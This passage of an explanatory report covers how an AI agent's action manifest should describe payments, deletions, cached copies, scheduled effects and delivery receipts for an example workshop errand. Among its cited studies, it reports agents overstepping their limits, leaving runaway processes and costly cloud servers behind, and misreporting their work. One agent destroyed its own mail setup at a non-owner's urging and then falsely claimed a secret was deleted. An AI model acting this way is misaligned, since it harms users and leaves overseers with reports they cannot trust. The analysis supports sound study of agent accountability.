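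ACP can report more of what happens after checkout. The merchant creates an order when checkout is complete, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page lists webhooks for order confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds. If the caterer used them, the agent's platform could receive notice of Wednesday's refund without anyone checking the card account. The platform would need to still be accepting webhooks by then, and to connect the refund with Monday's task.

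Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly helps merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. In Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat, the agent also sends its purpose, whether the customer has an account with the merchant and, optionally, payment details. The signature is tied to a time, and according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, nobody can reuse an old request. A caterer could therefore show that a Visa-approved agent had visited to make a purchase, but it would need something else, such as an AP2 mandate, to show that the user had agreed to this deposit.

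### Where adoption stands

Company support for agent payments has grown much faster than agent purchases. More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is now developing it further. But a firm can support a protocol without processing any payments through it. In July, Mastercard cited research that put agents' share of global online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) also quotes Visa's chief executive, who expects the volume to remain "very small" through the company's 2027 financial year. These figures cover all agent purchases, so the share with a signed mandate is probably smaller still.

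ACP's first large deployment was Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that Walmart offered about 200,000 products there from November 2025 but ended the trial by March. Shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase in the chat as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. OpenAI has since dropped the feature. These results are stronger evidence against buying inside a chat window than against the protocol, which any AI platform can adopt.

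Dots make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to US Pro subscribers on 13 November and works with merchants' existing payment systems. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), each approval requires a check such as a fingerprint and creates a record of the purchase the user authorised. The card network gives the merchant a substitute card number instead of the real one. The digits on the caterer's receipt may therefore not match the user's card, and a manifest that includes both sets of digits would make a refund easier to trace.

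In September, Shopify, which runs the checkouts of many online shops, began letting browser agents complete purchases at all its eligible merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). Orders from AI tools on Shopify had already grown 15-fold, but Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, describes tests by the firm QAwerk in which refunds, among other things, were not yet ready for agents. For now, a local caterer will probably take the deposit through an ordinary card form, and the agent will get an order number and an approval but no signed receipt.

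## Copies that survive a deletion

Line (e) of the workshop's log records the action "Deleted the public agenda page" and the result "Page deleted". The page gave Thursday as the date, so the user needs to know whether a client could still read it somewhere. That depends on what the website did with the page when the agent deleted it and on who had already copied it.

### Five meanings of "deleted"

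A service can return "deleted" when the data is in any of these states:

| State | What has happened to the agenda | Who can still get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The site has stopped showing the page but keeps it in place | Anyone who can edit the site |
| In the bin | The site has moved the page to a bin | The same people, until someone or a timer empties the bin |
| Gone from the live database | The site has no entry for the page | The hosting company, from a backup |
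| Gone from backups | The old backups have expired or newer ones have overwritten them | Perhaps an expert with access to the disks |
| Unrecoverable | The company has destroyed the storage, or the only key to the encrypted data | Nobody, from this service |

Google Drive keeps a file in its bin for 30 days unless someone empties the bin sooner. Google's retention policy allows about two months for removing deleted data from its live systems and up to six months for backups. An agent can look in the bin, but it can't inspect a hosting company's backups, so it has to rely on documentation for what happens after a file leaves the bin.

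When a deleted page describes an errand, moving it to the bin is usually the best outcome, because a user who decides to run the errand after all can restore the page. It is a bad outcome if the page contained a password, since the password can still be recovered.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers tried to make live agents fail, describes a deletion that reached none of the five states. A researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to delete an email about a secret, a made-up password. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and wiped the mail setup on its own machine. It then claimed that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the mail provider's website.

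The agent had deleted its access to the mailbox, so any later check through the same mail program would have found no email and seemed to confirm the deletion. A useful check had to use another route, such as the provider's website. The researchers point out that the agent could have asked her to change the password, which would have made every surviving copy harmless.

### Where the agenda may have gone

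Even if the website erases the page completely, other people and companies may have copies of it.

| Copy | How long it usually lasts | Can the agent check? | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's browser cache | Until the lifetime set by the site runs out, or longer if the browser reuses old pages | No | The visitor |
| Network cache | The same, unless the cache's operator sets another period | Partly, by requesting the page | The cache's operator, often at the site owner's request |
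| Search index | Until the search engine revisits the address, often days or weeks | Partly, by searching | The search engine |
| Web archive | Indefinitely | Often, by looking up the address | The archive |
| Download, printout or forwarded email | As long as the holder keeps it | No | The holder |
| Copy of a code repository | As long as its owner keeps it | Only if it is public | Its owner |
| Text stored by an AI system | Depends on the provider and on how the system stores it | Rarely | The provider, or the user for a saved chat |

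### 23 more hours in a cache

A cache stores recently fetched pages so that they don't have to be fetched again. Browsers have caches, and many websites also pay a content delivery network, a company whose computers around the world keep copies of a site close to its visitors. When a website sends a page, it can include a lifetime in seconds, such as "max-age=86400". During that lifetime, a cache may serve its copy without contacting the website.

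Suppose a network cache stores the agenda at 09:10 on Monday with a lifetime of 86,400 seconds (24 hours), and the agent deletes the page at 10:10. Visitors who go through that cache can still read "Thursday" for another 23 hours, until 09:10 on Tuesday. After that, the cache has to contact the website, which returns a "not found" error.

Other caches will have stored the page at other times. A client who opened it at 10:09 on Monday could see it in her own browser until 10:09 on Tuesday, so the manifest should allow the full 24 hours from the deletion. A network cache normally sends the age of its copy with the page, and the browser subtracts that age from the 24-hour lifetime. If the age is missing, even 24 hours from the deletion can be too short, because a browser that gets the page at 09:00 on Tuesday may keep it until 09:00 on Wednesday.

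Some sites don't set a lifetime for cached copies of their pages, so the browser estimates one. According to the web's caching standard, a typical estimate is 10% of the time since the page last changed, which gives three days for a page last edited 30 days ago.

The agent should read the page's cache lifetime before deleting it, because afterwards the address returns only an error with its own cache settings. The agent can also ask the content delivery network to drop its copies, if the user's company has given it permission, but it can't clear copies stored in other people's browsers. A "not found" message doesn't prove that the client can no longer see the page, since the agent's request may have gone to a different cache from the one that serves the client.

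### Search results and web archives

Search engines store the text of pages they visit so that they can search it quickly. The agenda's title and a line containing "Thursday" may therefore still appear in results until the search engine revisits the address and finds nothing there. Google lets anyone report a result whose page is gone. A site's owner can also hide a result for about six months, which is normally long enough for Google to detect the deletion.

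Web archives keep old pages on purpose. The largest, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, saves pages both automatically and at visitors' request. An agent can look up the agenda's address there and list the date of each saved copy, so these are among the few surviving copies that a manifest can report as fact. If the agent finds none, another archive may still have one. A site's owner can ask the Internet Archive to take a page down, but the archive may refuse.

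An archived agenda is unlikely to mislead a client because the Wayback Machine shows the date of the copy, but a search result is riskier because it looks current.

The agent may have been wrong to delete the page. If it had put "The workshop has moved to Friday" at the same address, caches and search engines would have picked up the new date when they next updated their copies. A client who had downloaded the old agenda could also have checked it against the page. With the page deleted, that client finds an error message and may well trust the old agenda.

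### Clones and forks on GitHub

Many small websites are built from files in a public GitHub repository. If the agenda came from one, deleting the file would remove it only from the latest version, because the repository also stores every earlier version. Its owner can rewrite that history, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the file may still be accessible in several places:

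- Clones are copies on other people's computers. Only their owners can clean them.
- Forks are copies in other people's GitHub accounts. The owner of the original has to ask each fork's owner to remove the file or delete the fork, and GitHub can't provide their contact details.
- Cached views are pages on GitHub that show an old version to anyone who has its identifier. GitHub's staff can remove these, along with references in pull requests.

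GitHub's staff do this only for sensitive data, and only if they decide that changing the exposed password or key wouldn't be enough. An agenda with the wrong day on it would not qualify.

A removed file can also return to the repository if a colleague merges the latest changes into a clone from before the rewrite and pushes the result. An agent that checked the history and found it clean could therefore be wrong a day later. A rewrite can also draw attention to the file, because someone with an old clone can compare it with the new history and see what the owner removed.

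For these reasons, GitHub recommends first cancelling any exposed password or key, which may make rewriting the history unnecessary. If the agenda contained a link to a video call, the agent could also cancel that link and would then not need to know who had a copy.

Many users don't expect deleted data to survive like this. Truffle Security's *Anyone can access deleted and private repo data GitHub* reports that the firm raised the problem with GitHub, then concluded from GitHub's documentation that GitHub had designed repositories to work this way. The firm objects that the average user assumes outsiders can't reach anything in a private repository. An agent that reports "the repository is now private" would encourage that assumption.

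### What Copilot could still read

An AI system can have a copy of a page in at least three forms. An assistant may look the page up in a search engine's stored copy. A user may have pasted the page into a chat that the provider keeps. A developer may have included the page in the text used to train a model.

According to *Wayback Copilot* (2025), a report by the security company Lasso, one of Lasso's own repositories was public by mistake for a short time before the company made it private. GitHub then returned "not found" to outsiders, but Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, still returned content from the repository because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached the pages while they were public.

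Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picked out those that GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing for cached pages. From Bing's cache, it extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations and found more than 300 private keys and other secrets. Lasso doesn't report asking Copilot about each repository. It also doesn't report how many missing repositories had left no copy, so readers can't estimate from these figures how likely a brief exposure is to leave one.

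Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable. Lasso (2025) reports that it warned Microsoft in November 2024 and that Microsoft responded in January 2025 by restricting public access to Bing's cache. Bing also removed the link that let people open cached pages. The fix was incomplete, because on 14 January Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from another repository that was no longer on GitHub. The code belonged to a tool for bypassing safety controls on Microsoft's AI services, and Microsoft was already taking legal action against the group behind it.

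That test is almost two years old, and Copilot may have lost access since. But the removal of the cached-page link still makes deletions harder to check. Google had dropped its own link in 2024, so an agent can no longer open either company's stored copy of the agenda to see which day it shows.

Asking a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether a copy survives. When Lasso asked ChatGPT about a repository that had gone private, it produced hypothetical content based on the repository's name. Similarly, if an agent deletes a workshop agenda and a chatbot still says the workshop is on Thursday, the chatbot may have a copy of the agenda or may be guessing.

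Copies in training data are even harder to check. A model doesn't store its training text as separate documents that someone could look up, and if it fails to reproduce a sentence, that doesn't prove the sentence wasn't in the training data. A developer can drop the page from future training sets, but removing its influence from an existing model means retraining the model or using methods that are still unreliable. A model is unlikely to reproduce an agenda word for word if it appeared only once on one website, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data.

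### The duty to tell recipients

Sometimes the law requires the user's company to try to have the copies deleted too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union (2016) adopted to protect personal data, places this duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Suppose the agenda names a speaker who consented to being listed and now withdraws that consent.

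Under Article 17, the company must erase her data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. One ground is that she has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. Exceptions include data needed for freedom of expression, legal claims and records the law requires, such as those of the $400 deposit.

Because the company had made the page public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take "reasonable steps" to inform other controllers that hold copies or links. The steps required depend on the available technology and the cost. In *Proximus*, a 2022 case about a telephone directory, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator may order a publisher to take such steps to inform search engines.

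When the company erases the data, Article 19 requires it to tell every person and organisation it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". It must also tell the speaker who they are if she asks. Emailing the 12 workshop guests would be easy, but finding every anonymous visitor to a public page would probably be impossible. Article 19 doesn't require recipients to confirm deletion, so a manifest could include "told 12 recipients" but not "12 copies erased".

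The agent's log of sent messages would help the company work out whom to tell. But the log may contain the speaker's name, and so may the snapshot of the page that the agent's software took before the deletion. Keeping the old text is good practice for most edits because it lets the user undo them. When the purpose is to erase personal data, the agent's operator has to delete its own copies too, and the manifest should record the page's address and the time but not its text.

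### How erasure works in practice

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports on a joint review in which 32 authorities collected answers from 764 controllers. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many controllers excluded backups from erasure requests by default without giving a reason, and some waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, because an organisation may need it intact after an attack. In that case, the organisation should keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The regulators haven't yet settled what "without undue delay" means for a backup.

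Other controllers mistook weaker measures for erasure. Some let people close an account but kept the data behind it. Some masked part of a record or replaced the name with a code, which doesn't count as erasure if someone can still identify the person. One controller believed that erasure requests didn't cover personal data in emails. An agent that asked any of these organisations to erase something could have received a false confirmation that the organisation itself believed.

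The review probably gives too favourable a picture. Answering was often voluntary for the 7,943 controllers the authorities contacted, and organisations with poor procedures had more reason not to answer. Most of those that answered had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so they were often describing procedures they had never used. The questionnaire also asked about informing recipients, but none of the review's seven recurring issues concerns that duty, so it is unclear how often recipients are told about an erasure.

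The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Some controllers already use software that automatically records each deletion it makes. Such a record would be better evidence for a manifest than "Page deleted", though it would cover only the systems the software can reach.

### What line (e) may claim

When an agent records a deletion in a manifest, it should name the one system the entry covers and the state the data reached there. If the website moved the agenda to a bin, the agent should write "moved to the bin". It should write "permanently deleted" only if documentation shows that the service also clears its backups and enough time has passed for it to have done so. It should not write "no copies remain" about a page that was public, because no evidence available to it could support that claim.

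If the agent read the page's cache lifetime beforehand and checked the address afterwards, line (e) could read: "I moved the agenda page to the website's bin on Monday at 10:10, and you can restore it for 30 days. At 10:15 the public address returned 'not found'. Some visitors may still see the old page until about 10:10 on Tuesday, and search results may show Thursday for longer. The Wayback Machine has one copy, from last month. I can't tell who downloaded the page, so I suggest telling the four outside guests that the old agenda is wrong."

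## Delayed and recurring effects

The agent finished the workshop errand on Monday, but the two items in line (f) of its log would have most of their effects later. The reminder email was due on Wednesday, and the booking tool's trial would eventually turn into a paid subscription. In a manifest written on Monday, the agent can report what it set up, but it can only forecast what will happen on Wednesday or next month.

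### Four kinds of later effect

A scheduled single effect happens once, at a set time. A standing effect comes from something the agent leaves in place, which keeps producing effects. A granted permission lets someone else act later, and a commitment that falls due has consequences on a set date unless someone acts first.

| Kind | Example | Where its record is | Can the agent list it when the task ends? |
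|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled single effect | A timed email | The mail service, or the agent's own scheduler | Usually, if its tools can read that schedule |
| Standing effect | A subscription, forwarding rule, recurring event or background process | The seller's billing system, the mailbox settings, the calendar, or the computer running the process | Often, but it has to look in each place separately |
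| Granted permission | The booking tool's access to the user's calendar | The calendar account's list of connected apps | The permission, sometimes; its later use, no |
| Commitment that falls due | Catering that the user can cancel free of charge until Wednesday noon | The caterer's terms, or an email | Only if it read the terms and kept the date |

Some agents have good lists of their own jobs. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can list and cancel the tasks it has scheduled in a session. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a coding agent with a tool that lists each background task's status and running time. But these lists cover only jobs the agent's own software tracks, so neither would include a subscription or a forwarding rule.

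Permissions are easy to overlook because nothing happens when the agent grants one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, warns that an access token can remain valid after the consent that justified it has ended. If the booking tool got access to the user's calendar at sign-up, cancelling the trial might not remove that access.

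A commitment may not be recorded in any system the agent can read. For example, a caterer's deadline might appear deep in its terms, and an agent that accepted the terms without noting the date can't recover it from the log.

A standing effect can also be a setting that nobody thinks of as a job. In an example from *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), one agent sets a shared tool to write dates with the year first. Another agent later uses the tool, expects the month first, and gets its analysis wrong, but the ordinary log shows only a successful call.

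### The reminder and the free trial

Suppose the agent did the errand on Monday 7 December and scheduled the reminder for 10:00 on Wednesday. It wrote "Room 4" in the text, and the mail service will send that text even if the calendar has changed by then. If a colleague updates the calendar on Tuesday to move the workshop to Room 9, the reminder will still direct all 12 guests to Room 4. Guests may well believe it, since it will arrive after the calendar change.

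The agent could have avoided this by leaving out the room and linking to the calendar event, or by scheduling a task that looks up the room just before sending. Ding and colleagues describe a stricter design in which software rechecks the conditions behind an approved action when the action is due, and blocks it if they have changed.

Whether the reminder goes out depends on where the agent stored it. A mail service will normally send a scheduled email even if the user's computer is off, and Anthropic's cloud tasks also keep running. But a task in a Claude Code session runs only while the program is open and idle. If the user closed the program on Tuesday and resumed the session on Thursday, Claude Code would not restore a one-time task whose time had passed. The message "Reminder scheduled" would have been true on Monday, but no guest would have received the reminder.

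Suppose the trial is free for 14 days and then costs $20 a month. The first charge comes on 21 December, and if nobody cancels, the user pays $240 in 12 monthly charges within a year of the errand.

When an agent starts a free trial for a user, the main effect is that the user has agreed to a recurring charge that begins unless someone stops it. "Started a free trial" is true but omits this, and comparing the account before and after the task would show no charge. "Signed you up for a $20-a-month subscription, with the first two weeks free" describes the same click and makes clear that the user needs to decide whether to keep the subscription. This wording still describes the action by its most immediate result, since the agent accepted the monthly price when it signed up and only the charges come later.

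### Jobs that agents left running

*Agents of Chaos*, the study of live agents, describes a routine request that left two scripts running. A researcher asked an agent to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch whether the file went stale. The agent started one background script to update the file and another to monitor it, neither with a stopping condition, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, the agent correctly predicted that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later. It still left both running and offered to build a larger version.

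A user of the code editor Cursor describes a similar case in *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*. Four software tests that the editor's agent had started were still running 19 to more than 25 hours later, each using about a full processor core. They had kept running after the editor closed, and its terminal panel didn't show them. The user found them by listing the computer's processes. A reply on Cursor's forum calls this a known bug.

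Anything an agent leaves running costs more on rented computers. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent chose five large servers, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which created duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, and members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon itself spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project and failed to notice for nearly five months.

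*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer infrastructure, gives some figures on how often agents fail to clean up after themselves, though only two of its 12 tasks checked for this. In one, agents passed 1 of 54 cleanup checks, because a marker from the incident remained in almost every run. In the other, they passed 188 of 432 (44%). A test that only checked whether the repaired service worked would have missed these failures. Other benchmarks may miss similar failures. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) found that the documentation for several benchmarks doesn't state what happens to unfinished processes before scoring.

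### Why an agent may not recognise its own work

By Wednesday, the agent may no longer have any record that it scheduled the reminder. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) explains that a language model retains nothing between sessions, so the software around it has to carry information forward. In the setup it describes, the software adds a memory file to every new session and starts the agent every 30 minutes to carry out a list of tasks the agent has written for itself. If the agent didn't record the trial in the memory file or the task list, its next session starts without any mention of it.

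Services often record only the user's account, even when an agent took the action. A reminder scheduled by an agent sits in the user's mailbox under the user's name, next to emails that the user scheduled personally. An agent that finds it later can't tell who created it, and might leave a wrong reminder alone or delete one that the user wanted. An agent can also mistake its own messages for another's even when they are correctly labeled. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* read its own earlier chat messages, which carried its ID, and took them for the work of a second copy of itself. It then posted its source code publicly to compare the two.

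Monitoring software can also lose the connection between a delayed effect and the user's request. It often tracks the programs an agent starts, and the programs that those start in turn. *AgentLoupe* (2026) points out that an unrelated process may trigger a stored effect after the agent has exited. For example, if the computer's scheduler runs a job that the agent saved an hour earlier, the chain of programs leads back to the scheduler instead of the user's request.

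The agent can partly remedy this by recording each lasting item's identifier in the manifest, along with where the user can cancel it. If a service has a description field, the agent can also write "created by agent for the workshop, 7 December" there.

### Linking an effect to its reasons

In their survey, Ding and colleagues propose that agents also link each "external commitment" to the records that justified it. They use the term broadly, for any change an agent has made outside its own memory, including payments, sent messages and deleted files. If a record turns out to be wrong, the agent can follow the links to find a limited set of effects to repair.

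In the workshop case, one record might state that the workshop is on Friday and another that it is in Room 4. If the date is wrong, the first record's links lead to the calendar, the customer database, the caterer's email and the reminder. If only the room is wrong, the second record's links lead to the reminder, and the agent doesn't need to contact the caterer. The booking tool trial should link to a record of the user's statement that called for such a tool. If no such record exists, the user has a good reason to cancel the trial.

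The links cover only effects the agent recorded, so they would miss a courier rebooked by an automation the agent couldn't see. They also don't reverse any effects. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, and only 27 provide any rollback mechanism, meaning a way to revert a change or repair its consequences.

The 27 is a rough estimate. When a second person coded a sample, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked for rollback. The figure also combines correcting a fact in the agent's own memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing an effect in an outside system. The last of these matters most for a manifest and, according to the survey, is rarer than the total suggests. The count covers only research, and a user can cancel the trial on the seller's website whether or not the agent has a rollback mechanism.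 But it suggests that a manifest should tell the user how to cancel each item, because the agent may be unable to.

### How long to keep looking

An observation window is the period after an action during which someone checks for its effects. For the workshop, three common windows would give very different results.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| After an hour | A bounced email, a trial that failed to start, a process still running | A room change on Tuesday, every charge for the trial |
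| After a day | A reply from the caterer, costs that appear slowly | The reminder, the catering deadline, every charge for the trial |
| After a month | The reminder as sent, a missed deadline, the first $20 charge | The other $220 of the first year, later use of the calendar access |

How long an agent should watch for an effect also depends on which record it reads. According to InfoQ, Amazon's activity log shows a new server within minutes, but the server's cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. An agent that checked only the bill after an hour could have reported no cost while the servers were running.

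The check after a month catches the most, but by then the guests have already gone to the wrong room. For effects with known dates, checking shortly before each date is better. The agent could compare the reminder with the calendar at 09:00 on Wednesday and ask the user about the trial on 18 December.

Some effects have no known start or end date, and no monitoring period is long enough to catch them all, because something the agent left in place can act after the last check. A monthly subscription produces charges for as long as it exists. An app may leave its calendar access unused for a year and then use it.

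Expiry dates limit recurring effects better than longer observation windows do. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a recurring task in a session runs one last time after seven days and then deletes itself, which limits how long a forgotten task can continue. Most subscriptions renew until someone cancels them, so an agent that signs a user up for a free trial should cancel it immediately if the seller lets the user keep the free period.

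### Reissue the manifest or close it

One way to handle later effects is to reissue the manifest as they occur. The user would learn that the reminder had gone out, the catering deadline had passed, and the first $20 had left the account. Each new version can also correct mistakes in the manifest closed on Monday and add effects that nobody expected.

Keeping the manifest current requires someone to keep checking, with continued access to the mailbox, the calendar and the booking tool. A monthly check is itself a standing effect, with its own permissions and possibly its own costs, so it belongs in the manifest too. Users may stop reading after the third version, or act on an old one. An agent that ends with its session can't reissue the manifest.

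The alternative is a final manifest with a list of open items:

- **Wednesday 9 December, 10:00:** A reminder naming Room 4 goes to 12 guests. You can edit or delete it in your scheduled mail.
- **Wednesday 9 December, 12:00:** Last chance to cancel the catering without losing the $400 deposit.
- **Monday 21 December:** The booking tool starts charging $20 a month ($240 over 12 months). Cancel by 20 December to pay nothing.
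- **No end date:** The booking tool can read your calendar until you remove its access.

This needs no continued access, and the user can copy the dates into a calendar. But it relies on the user to act, and free trials are profitable partly because people forget to cancel them.

For most errands, the final manifest with open items is the better default because it still works if the agent never runs again. If the agent keeps running, it can add dated updates when an open item closes or when it learns something that contradicts the original. It should leave the original text in place so the user can see the version they relied on.

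The manifest must also record when the agent stopped work, which may not be obvious. In *AI agent triggered itself when I was at lunch*, a Cursor user reports that an agent became active while they were away. A reply on the forum explains that a session left mid-turn can resume when the computer wakes or reconnects to the network. The chat had no time stamps, so the user couldn't verify what the agent had done. A manifest issued before lunch would have been out of date by the time the user got back.

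## What receipts, delivery logs and traces prove

When an agent's action affects a system the agent can't read, that system may still return a receipt, which is any message or record that gives evidence of the effect, such as a bounced email or an order confirmation. How much a receipt proves depends on who or what issued it and what information the issuer had access to. If an agent emails a caterer to book Friday, the mail server can confirm that it stored the email, but not that anyone at the firm agreed to the date.

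### Five steps for an email

Other people's systems can accept an email, deliver it and display it, and then a person may read it and act on it. Each step needs its own evidence.

| Step | Best evidence | Who issues it | How it goes wrong | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A reply code starting with 2 | The receiving mail server | The server may still fail to deliver the message | Often only that the agent's tool doesn't pass the code on |
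| Delivered | A "delivered" notice | The last mail server to handle the message | The "mailbox" may be a junk folder or a mailing list | Very little, because most senders never ask for one |
| Displayed | A read receipt or a loaded tracking image | The recipient's mail program, or the sender's image server | Software can trigger either one without a reader | Very little |
| Read | A reply that responds to the content | The recipient, or software that answers for them | The reader may have missed the important line | Little at first, somewhat more after a few days |
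| Acted on | A new order confirmation | The caterer | The caterer may change it later | Little, because people often act without replying |

The "Message accepted" in the workshop's log is weaker evidence than the first row. It came from the user's own mail provider, which had only agreed to send the email. The provider then contacts the caterer's mail server, gives it the address and waits for a reply code. A code starting with 2 means that the server takes responsibility for delivering the message or telling the sender that it failed (Moore, 2003, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Service Extension for Delivery Status Notifications (DSNs)*). This code normally stays in the provider's logs. The agent could therefore have a "Message accepted" for an email that the caterer's server refused a second later.

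The sender can ask for a notice if delivery succeeds, fails or runs late, or ask for none at all. Without a request, servers report failures and sometimes delays. Moore and Vaudreuil (2003), in *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications*, define five results that a notice can contain:

- "Failed" means that the server has given up.
- "Delayed" means that it is still trying.
- "Delivered" means that the message reached the address the sender gave.
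- "Relayed" means that it went to a system that doesn't promise to report success.
- "Expanded" means that the address stood for several others and the server sent the message on to them. Some of those deliveries may still fail.

A "delivered" notice for an email means only that the message is available in the recipient's mailbox, even if the recipient's computer never fetches it. If the address belongs to a mailing list, the notice means only that the list's software received the message, and the list may still refuse to pass it on. Moore also describes a way to keep a forwarding address confidential, in which any later bounce goes to someone other than the original sender. An agent could therefore have a "delivered" notice for an email that never reached a person.

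Read receipts come from the recipient's mail program. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017) lets the program ignore a request for a receipt without telling the sender, and recommends not sending receipts by default, so a missing receipt is normal. A receipt marked "displayed" means that the program showed the message to someone using the mailbox, but doesn't guarantee that they read or understood it. If the receipt is marked "deleted", they may have seen the message first. "Processed" means that rules or other software handled the message, and there may be no person reading the mailbox, for example if a caterer's AI agent takes the bookings.

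Each receipt also records whether a person's instruction or an automatic rule produced it. This label doesn't prove that a person was involved, because a program may report an automatic receipt as a manual one to keep its settings private, and anyone who can forge an email can also forge a receipt.

A tracking image is a tiny, invisible image that a sender puts in an email to detect when it is opened, without asking the recipient. The image has a web address unique to that recipient, and the sender's server records when something loads it. Since 2021, Apple's Mail app has offered a privacy feature that hides the recipient's IP address and loads images in the background after an email arrives, so the server records an "open" even if nobody has read the email. Security software that scans incoming mail can also load the image. If a mail program blocks images, the recipient can read the email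 without the server recording anything. If the agent's email tool reports "opened at 10:04", the manifest should claim at most that something loaded the image at 10:04.

A reply is better evidence than any of these. If the caterer answers "Friday's fine, same menu?", that shows the email arrived and a person or some software read the new date, even without a notice or a read receipt. It doesn't show that the caterer has moved the order in its calendar. For evidence of that, the agent could ask for an updated confirmation with the order number and date.

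### What the absence of a bounce is worth

Agents usually get no receipt for an email, so the most common evidence of delivery is that it didn't bounce. The strength of that evidence depends on how often emails to false addresses bounce and how likely the address was to be real in the first place.

Suppose that half of the addresses an agent uses are real. An email to a real address produces no bounce 98% of the time, and an email to a false one produces no bounce 20% of the time. These figures are assumptions chosen for the example. Of 200 emails, 100 go to real addresses, and 98 of those don't bounce. The other 100 go to false addresses, and 20 of those don't bounce either. That leaves 118 emails without a bounce, of which 98 went to real addresses:

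$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{no bounce}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

If a message doesn't bounce, the chance that the address is real rises from 50% to about 83%. If it does bounce, the chance falls from 50% to about 2% (2 of 82), so a bounce is much stronger evidence than no bounce.

The result depends on the assumptions. If only 10% of the addresses are real, the chance that an address is real after no bounce is only about 35%. That assumption may be closer to the truth for agents that invent most of their addresses, as AI Village's did. Some companies' servers also accept mail for any address at their domain. If false addresses there never bounce, getting no bounce is no evidence that an address is real, and the chance stays at about 50%.

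The absence of a bounce is weaker evidence when the agent checks early. Moore and Vaudreuil give the example of a server that reports a delay after a few hours and gives up after a few days. If the agent checks when only half of the eventual bounces have arrived, the chance in the original example drops from 83% to about 62%. So "no bounce by 10:15" is more useful in a manifest than "no bounce".

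Even a real address may be the wrong one. If the agent guessed the caterer's address and the mailbox belongs to someone else, the email won't bounce, and a stranger will learn about the workshop.

### What a webhook log shows

A service that sends webhooks usually logs them. GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries* explains that its log holds the contents of each request, the time GitHub sent it and the receiving server's response. Only the response comes from the receiver. As with email, a status code starting with 2 means success.

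GitHub and the payment company Stripe have quite different rules about what happens after a failure and how long the evidence lasts.

| | GitHub | Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries | None | For up to three days, at growing intervals |
| Resending by hand | Within 3 days | Within 15 days from the dashboard, or 30 days from the command line |
| How far back the records go | 3 days of deliveries | 30 days of events through the programming interface |

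The GitHub figures come from its log documentation and *Redelivering webhooks*. Administrators could page back to a webhook's first delivery until GitHub's *Webhook Log Retention Limited to 30 Days* (2018) announced a limit. The limit is now three days, so someone who investigates a problem a week after the task will find no log entries from it. The agent's software would have to copy the relevant entries soon after the task, and only an administrator or owner can give it access to them.

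A success code shows that the receiving server got the message, not that it did the work. Stripe tells developers to return the code before any slow processing. For example, a program must answer Stripe before it marks a customer's invoice as paid in the accounting system. If the accounting system then fails, Stripe's log still shows "Delivered", but the invoice stays marked as unpaid. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* similarly suggests answering on arrival and putting the work in a queue. A success code therefore shows less about the result when the receiving program follows this advice.

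A request can also succeed even though the log shows a failure code. According to *Handling failed webhook deliveries*, GitHub records a delivery as failed if the receiving server takes more than 10 seconds to respond. Suppose a courier program received its webhooks under the same rule and took 12 seconds to move the workbook delivery to Friday before responding. The log would show a failure although the courier had the new date, and an administrator who sent the message again might cause a second rebooking fee.

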